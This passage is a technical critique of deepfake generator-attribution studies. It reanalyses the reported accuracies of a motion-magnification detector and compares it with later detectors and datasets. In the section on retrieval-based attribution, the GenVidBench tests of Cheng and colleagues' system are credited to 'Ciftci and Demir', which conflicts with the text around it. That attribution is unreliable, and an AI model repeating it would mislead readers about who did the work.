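| Indian | 90.83% | 94.87% | 81.94% | 87.18% |

Whole-video accuracy ranges from 84.21% for Asian women to 97.44% for American men. Demir and Çiftçi suspect that generators produce some faces less faithfully than others and that this skews detection. They leave further analysis to future work.

Ciftci and Demir's explanation depends on the quality of the generators, so it can only apply to errors on fakes. If the detector had wrongly flagged more real videos of Asian women, generator quality wouldn't be the cause, and the errors would harm people who had uploaded genuine footage. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately for each group. It also isn't obvious that less faithful fakes would be harder to attribute, since they should contain more of the flaws that the detector uses.

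The gap may also be mostly due to chance. The paper doesn't give group sizes, but nearly all the video percentages fit groups of 37 to 39. If so, the detector got 32 of 38 videos of Asian women right and 38 of 39 videos of American men. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, which overstates the evidence for a real gap because Demir and Çiftçi picked out the most extreme pair among ten groups.

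The 93.59% accuracy for African women requires at least 78 videos, which doesn't fit the inferred group sizes. The ten video accuracies also average 91.8%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 94.03% if the groups are about equal. The breakdown is too small and too inconsistent to establish a bias or rule one out.

### Later results on the same datasets

Other researchers have since reached similar accuracy without magnifying motion. In *FAME*, Ahmad, Peng and Chang (2025) describe a small network that takes ten ordinary face frames from each video. It extracts features from each frame with part of VGG19, then uses an LSTM with attention, which gives more weight to the most informative frames. On FaceForensics++, it identified the generator of 97.50% of the fakes.

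FAME had an easier task than the motion detector. It chose among four generators, without FaceShifter or a real class, so it could not mistake a fake for a real video. The motion detector chose among six classes, yet its 2022 figures for the same four generators average 98.1%. It would probably have done better without the real class, since most of its errors on these fakes were to label them real. But FAME's result shows that a network can tell these generators apart almost as well from unmagnified frames, so high accuracy on FaceForensics++ is weak evidence that magnification is necessary.

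FAME's results also cast doubt on the older baselines. Xception, the strongest ordinary network in Demir and Çiftçi's comparison at 83.50%, reached 92.32% in the FAME test. The missing real class probably explains some of the difference, and better training may explain the rest. Either way, the 83.50% does not reliably indicate how well an ordinary network can identify generators.

Ahmad and colleagues report 96.77% accuracy for FAME on FakeAVCeleb. The motion detector's reported accuracy is 94.03%, but the two sets of classes barely match. Ahmad and colleagues used five categories of fake. Two are separate FSGAN categories, and another appears to combine FaceSwap with Wav2Lip. A fourth appears to contain real footage with a cloned voice, which would make it close to a real class for a network that ignores sound. FAME labelled all of that category correctly. Ahmad and colleagues did not compare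 FAME with the motion detector on either dataset.

Ahmad, Zhang and Mao reported 95.9% on FakeAVCeleb in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (April 2026). Their network analyses 16 face frames and four seconds of sound, and learns to detect fakes and identify their generators at the same time. Unlike Demir and Çiftçi, they set aside 220 videos for validation and tested on another 220. The test set had 75 real videos, 75 Wav2Lip fakes, 57 FaceSwap fakes and only 13 FSGAN fakes.

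The 95.9% seems to cover only the 145 fakes, not all 220 videos. Every attribution figure in the paper's ablation, including this one, matches a whole number of videos out of 145, but most don't match a whole number out of 220. If so, the network named the wrong generator for six fakes. The new training objective the paper is named after, which aligns the traces a generator leaves in picture and sound, didn't improve this result. The network named 97.9% of the generators correctly without it, a difference of only three videos.

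Their network identified every Wav2Lip fake, the motion detector's worst class on this dataset. It also recognised all 75 real videos, compared with 91.43% for the motion detector. They had added 320 real videos from another dataset to the training set, which may have helped. Even with no errors in 75 videos, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 4%, or nearly 400 false alarms in the example of 10,000 uploads.

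## Testing the detector on generators it was not trained on

The motion detector can't identify a generator it wasn't trained on, because it assigns every video to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so some class always comes out highest. If it was trained on the five FaceForensics++ generators, it must either attribute a fake from a sixth generator to one of those five, which still flags the video as fake, or miss the fake by labeling it real.

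Demir and Çiftçi propose retraining the detector as the output of new generators appears. Retraining worked for the heartbeat source detector, which learned a sixth class from 1,000 labelled fakes. But someone first has to notice the new generator and collect fakes known to come from it. The detector is little help in spotting a new generator, because it has no class for "unknown". It could be set to give no answer when its highest probability is low, but the paper doesn't test this.

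### The in-the-wild test

Demir and Çiftçi ran the trained detector on "in the wild" portrait videos released with the real-or-fake detector in *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019). They did this instead of testing source detection across datasets because, they say, no two datasets with several labelled generators share the same set of generators. The fakes come from unknown generators, and the videos include large movements, difficult lighting and partly covered faces. The motion detector labelled 92.64% of the real videos as real.

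This result is mildly good news about false alarms, since the detector did no worse on unfamiliar real footage than on FaceForensics++, where it recognised 91% of real videos. It is very little evidence about how the detector handles unknown fakes, because a program that labelled every video as real would score 100% on this measure. If uncertain cases end up in the real class, as Demir and Çiftçi say they do, a detector that was uncertain about the whole collection would also score well.

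Demir and Çiftçi don't report what share of the fakes in the same collection the detector labelled as real. They seem to have looked at some of these fakes, because they report that large movements by the actors in deepfakes reduce accuracy. FakeCatcher's 91.07% accuracy on this collection isn't a usable comparison, because it counts both real videos and fakes.

### The 2025 retest

*Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (Kose, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing kind of evidence, but on different videos. Ciftci and Demir are two of the study's four authors, so it isn't an independent check. The reference list confirms that the study uses the WACV 2024 motion detector. The team rebuilt it with the recommended settings and a C3D network, but retrained it only to separate real videos from fakes.

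Ciftci and Demir compared their detector with FakeCatcher, which uses the pulse, and with ordinary image networks such as ResNet18 and EfficientNet. The table gives accuracy on FaceForensics++ in percent. They trained a separate model on real videos and one generator's fakes for each of the first five columns, and one model on all the data for the last column.

| Detector | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceShifter | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | All five |
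|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 99.96 | 99.28 | 99.08 | 99.42 | 99.67 | 99.38 |
| FakeCatcher | 96.73 | 95.12 | 95.65 | 96.04 | 93.31 | 96.14 |
| ResNet18 | 96.96 | 93.96 | 99.15 | 92.35 | 94.51 | 94.08 |
| Motion detector | 97.54 | 93.50 | 97.63 | 97.71 | 87.83 | 88.19 |

With one generator at a time, the motion detector is competitive and beats FakeCatcher on three of the five generators. With all five together, it comes last, eight points behind FakeCatcher and eleven behind EfficientNet.

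The 88.19% is surprisingly low given the original results. The motion detector's percentages in the single-generator columns are possible if four samples from each test video were scored, but not if each video was scored as a whole, so they are probably sample accuracies. In the 2024 paper, the detector put 95.92% of samples in the correct one of six classes. Merging its five generator classes into one "fake" class could not lower that figure, so if the test samples were the same, the original network should have scored at least 95.92% on the real-or-fake task.

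Kose and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. A larger share of real samples in the test set could explain some of it, because the original detector was weakest on those. Learning five kinds of residue under a single label may also be harder for the network than learning them under five separate labels. If so, the motion detector benefits from having each training fake labeled with its generator, but nobody has those labels for fakes from a new generator.

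### Leaving one generator out

Kose and colleagues imitated the arrival of a new generator by training each detector on real videos and fakes from four generators, then testing it on fakes from a fifth. They used Bayesian versions of the detectors, in which each network weight is a probability distribution rather than a fixed number. Running such a network many times with different sampled weights produces a range of answers, and the spread indicates how uncertain the network is. The table gives the percentage of the left-out generator's fakes that each detector identified. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

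| Left-out generator | Motion detector | FakeCatcher | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 93.91 | 96.14 | 97.75 |
| Face2Face | 64.50 | 70.27 | 91.25 |
| FaceShifter | 82.17 | 71.91 | 46.75 |
| FaceSwap | 52.00 | 83.43 | 18.25 |
| NeuralTextures | 69.75 | 67.86 | 70.92 |
| Average | 72.5 | 77.9 | 65.0 |
| Average without FaceSwap | 77.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 |

The motion detector classified more than a quarter of these unfamiliar fakes as real, and almost half of those from FaceSwap. The original source detector, which had been trained on FaceSwap fakes, labelled every FaceSwap test video correctly. So the source detector's success with FaceSwap depended heavily on that training.

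Kose and colleagues suggest that generalization improves as detectors use more kinds of information, from single images (ResNet18) to motion to the pulse and its frequencies (FakeCatcher). The averages rise in that order, but among the individual generators, only the results for FaceSwap do. ResNet18 was best on Deepfakes, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, and the motion detector was best on FaceShifter. Without FaceSwap, the three averages are within about one point of each other.

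The evidence for the proposed trend therefore comes from only one generator, and from one detector for each kind of information. The leave-one-out test omits EfficientNet, which did best in the ordinary real-or-fake test. FaceSwap may be unusual because it is the only face-swapping program of the five that uses ordinary computer graphics, so a detector learns little about it from the other face swaps in the training set. FakeCatcher's advantage may also be temporary, since some newer deepfakes carry over a believable pulse.

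These tests contain no real videos, so a detector that labeled every video fake would score 100%. Kose and colleagues don't report how often the same models labeled real videos fake, so the models are hard to rank. They also tested only whether the detectors could recognize a video as fake, and no detector could have named the left-out generator.

The Bayesian versions could still help if their uncertainty were higher on videos they misclassify. Kose and colleagues measure uncertainty with the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the average probability the network gives to each class. With two classes, the entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to about 0.69 for an even split. They recommend extra checks on videos with high uncertainty.

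The study's averages give limited support for using uncertainty to tell when a detector is wrong about a generator it was not trained on. The motion detector's average uncertainty was 0.236 on Deepfakes, where it caught 94% of the fakes, and 0.256 on FaceSwap, where it caught 52%. ResNet18 was less uncertain about FaceSwap (0.193), which it nearly always got wrong, than about NeuralTextures (0.252), which it mostly got right. Averages can hide differences between individual videos, but the study's leave-one-out curves that sort samples by uncertainty are for Deepfakes, the easiest case for all three detectors.

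### Source detection and attacks in the retest

Kose and colleagues also ran six-class source detection on FaceForensics++, but left out the motion detector. Accuracy was 99.46% for EfficientNet, 99.38% for MobileNet, 99.17% for Xception, 96.32% for ResNet18 and 91.26% for the pulse-based detector. The figures for the four image networks also appear to be per-sample accuracies, so the fairest comparison is with the motion detector's per-sample accuracy of 95.92%. All four networks scored higher than that without any magnification.

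The Xception result is almost 16 points above the 83.50% that Demir and Çiftçi reported for the same network, which adds to the doubts about their older baselines. The ordinary networks also seem to have recognised real footage better. If the overall figure is a plain average of six equal classes, EfficientNet labelled about 99.8% of real samples correctly.

The larger networks lost accuracy when converted to Bayesian form, with EfficientNet falling to 89.77%, and Kose and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. But the ordinary versions had scored above 99% on test data, so the drop could equally mean that large networks are difficult to convert. The claim that detectors based on human signals stay stable is also too broad. Conversion lowered the motion detector's accuracy by less than a point on all generators together, but by about ten points in the NeuralTextures test and nearly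 nine in the Face2Face test.

In the study, Kose and colleagues attacked only the Bayesian ResNet18, which misclassified almost everything after small deliberate changes to its input. They write in their discussion that all types of detector are vulnerable, but they report no attack on the motion detector. Demir and Çiftçi expect a human signal to make a detector harder to fool, but this is still untested for motion.

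### Known generators in other datasets

A detector can also fail on a generator it was trained on if the fakes come from another dataset. In *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025) trained five image networks to identify generators. Because they lacked matching datasets, they tested only the generators that two datasets had in common. Accuracy was about 98% on test images from the training dataset, but averaged between 21% and 24% on the same generators in other datasets, depending on the type of network.

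Those averages somewhat understate accuracy across datasets because they include FaceSwap, for which it was close to zero. FaceForensics++ and FakeAVCeleb use that name for different programs, so training on one would not be expected to help a network recognise the other. Without FaceSwap, the averages are between 27% and 31%, which is still a large drop. Networks that had learned to recognise Deepfakes from FaceForensics++ identified only 3–26% of the fakes in CelebDF, which were made with an improved version of the same method. For FaceShifter fakes in the ForgeryNet dataset, the range was 5–15%.

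Baxavanakis and colleagues suspect that differences between datasets in cameras, resolution, lighting and compression affect the results. A network may learn to identify a generator by features specific to one dataset, including how its makers processed and saved the fakes, rather than by the generator's own signature.

However, a generator's traces can still be recognised in a different dataset. Networks trained on FSGAN fakes from DFPlatter, a large and recent dataset, recognised 98–100% of the FSGAN fakes in FakeAVCeleb. Networks trained on FakeAVCeleb recognised only 13–39% of those in DFPlatter, so the result depends heavily on the training data. Baxavanakis and colleagues also found that networks trained to name generators were worse at detecting fakes in other datasets than networks trained to tell real from fake.

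All five networks take single frames as input, so this experiment doesn't test motion magnification. The motion detector might do better on unfamiliar generators, but its 97.77% accuracy isn't evidence of that, since its training and test videos both came from FaceForensics++. Demir and Çiftçi could have run the same kind of test on a single shared generator.

### Attribution of wholly synthetic video

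Much current work on identifying generators, usually called attribution, deals with videos in which a model creates every pixel from a text prompt or a still image. This task differs from identifying a face-swap tool. A face swap leaves most of the original footage intact and takes its head movements from a real person, so the generator's errors occupy a small area. In a fully synthetic video, errors can appear anywhere, including in the movement. The video may also contain no face, which would leave the motion detector with nothing to align.

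Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) identify 19 such generators in *SAGA*, which appeared at CVPR in 2026. They first train a network to tell real videos from synthetic ones, then adapt it to name generators using only 0.5% of the source labels. Overall accuracy was 94.99%, compared with 97.41% for a network trained with all the labels. The unweighted average over the 19 generators and the real class was only 89.1%, presumably because large classes count for more in the overall figure. The network correctly identified only 57% of videos from DynamiCrafter and 73% from Sora.

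SAGA recognised unfamiliar fakes much better than the detectors in the leave-one-out test. After training on ten generators, it separated real videos from fakes made by nine others with 99.86% accuracy. Kundu and colleagues also show that videos from several unseen generators form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, but they report no accuracy for identifying which of these generators made a video.

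Cheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution*, avoid a fixed list of generators by treating attribution as a search. Their system isolates fine detail in each frame, measures how that detail changes from frame to frame, and passes both to an existing video network, which converts them into numbers. The system then compares these numbers with those for stored reference videos and picks the source of the closest match. To add a new generator, a user only has to store some of its videos.

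Ciftci and Demir tested the system on real videos and videos from eight generators in the GenVidBench benchmark. With 100 reference videos per source, a video's closest match came from the right source 84.6% of the time. This fell to 68.0% with ten references per source and 32.8% with one. The abstract describes 20.5% as the system's accuracy, but the results show that this is its lead over the next-best method. The system did worse on real videos, matching only 60.5% of them to other real videos even with 100 references, so it would raise far more false alarms than the motion detector.

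Neither system magnifies motion, but one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is relevant to Demir and Çiftçi's idea. Adding the frame-to-frame changes raised mean average precision, a measure of how high the correct matches rank, from 66.8% to 76.9%. How a generator's errors change over time seems to help identify it, at least in wholly synthetic video, and a program can use those changes without magnifying them first.

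### The growing number of generators

The motion detector's two versions cover eight generators between them. *DeepfakeGenome* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects fakes from 100 face-forgery methods: 18 for swapping faces, 18 for transferring expressions, 16 for editing faces and 48 for creating whole faces. Of these methods, 35 use diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise. None of the motion detector's eight generators is a diffusion model, and Kose and colleagues also leave diffusion-based deepfakes to future work. Even *DeepfakeGenome* lacks the newest generators, because the team began the project in 2025.

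The collection consists of two million still images, so nobody can use it to test motion magnification. It does show that a longer list of methods makes attribution harder. The best network identified 36 methods with 91.6% accuracy when the test faces came from the same dataset as the training faces, and 83.6% when they came from another dataset. That drop is much smaller than the one Baxavanakis and colleagues found, perhaps because the training set was more varied.

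Wang and colleagues also use retrieval for unfamiliar methods. Given ten example images from a new method, their best single model found 86% of that method's images at a threshold set for a 1% false-rejection rate. They warn that images from different methods also differ in subject matter, so some matches may reflect what the pictures show.

In open-world attribution, a detector must group fakes from unknown generators without labelled examples of them. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Deepfake Attribution via Confidence-Aware Asymmetric Learning*, train on labelled images from known methods and an unlabelled mixture of known and new ones. In their main test, which had 41 classes including real faces, the system was 98.0% accurate on known classes and 76.5% accurate on new ones. When every method for creating whole faces was new, accuracy on the new classes fell to 67.5%. When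 the system was not given the number of classes in the main test, it estimated 39.

The accuracy on new classes measures only how well the method groups images by generator. Zheng and colleagues match the groups to the true labels in the way that gives the best overall score, but in practice an investigator would have to find out which program made the images in each group. The method also needs examples of the new fakes during training and, like DeepfakeGenome, works on still images.
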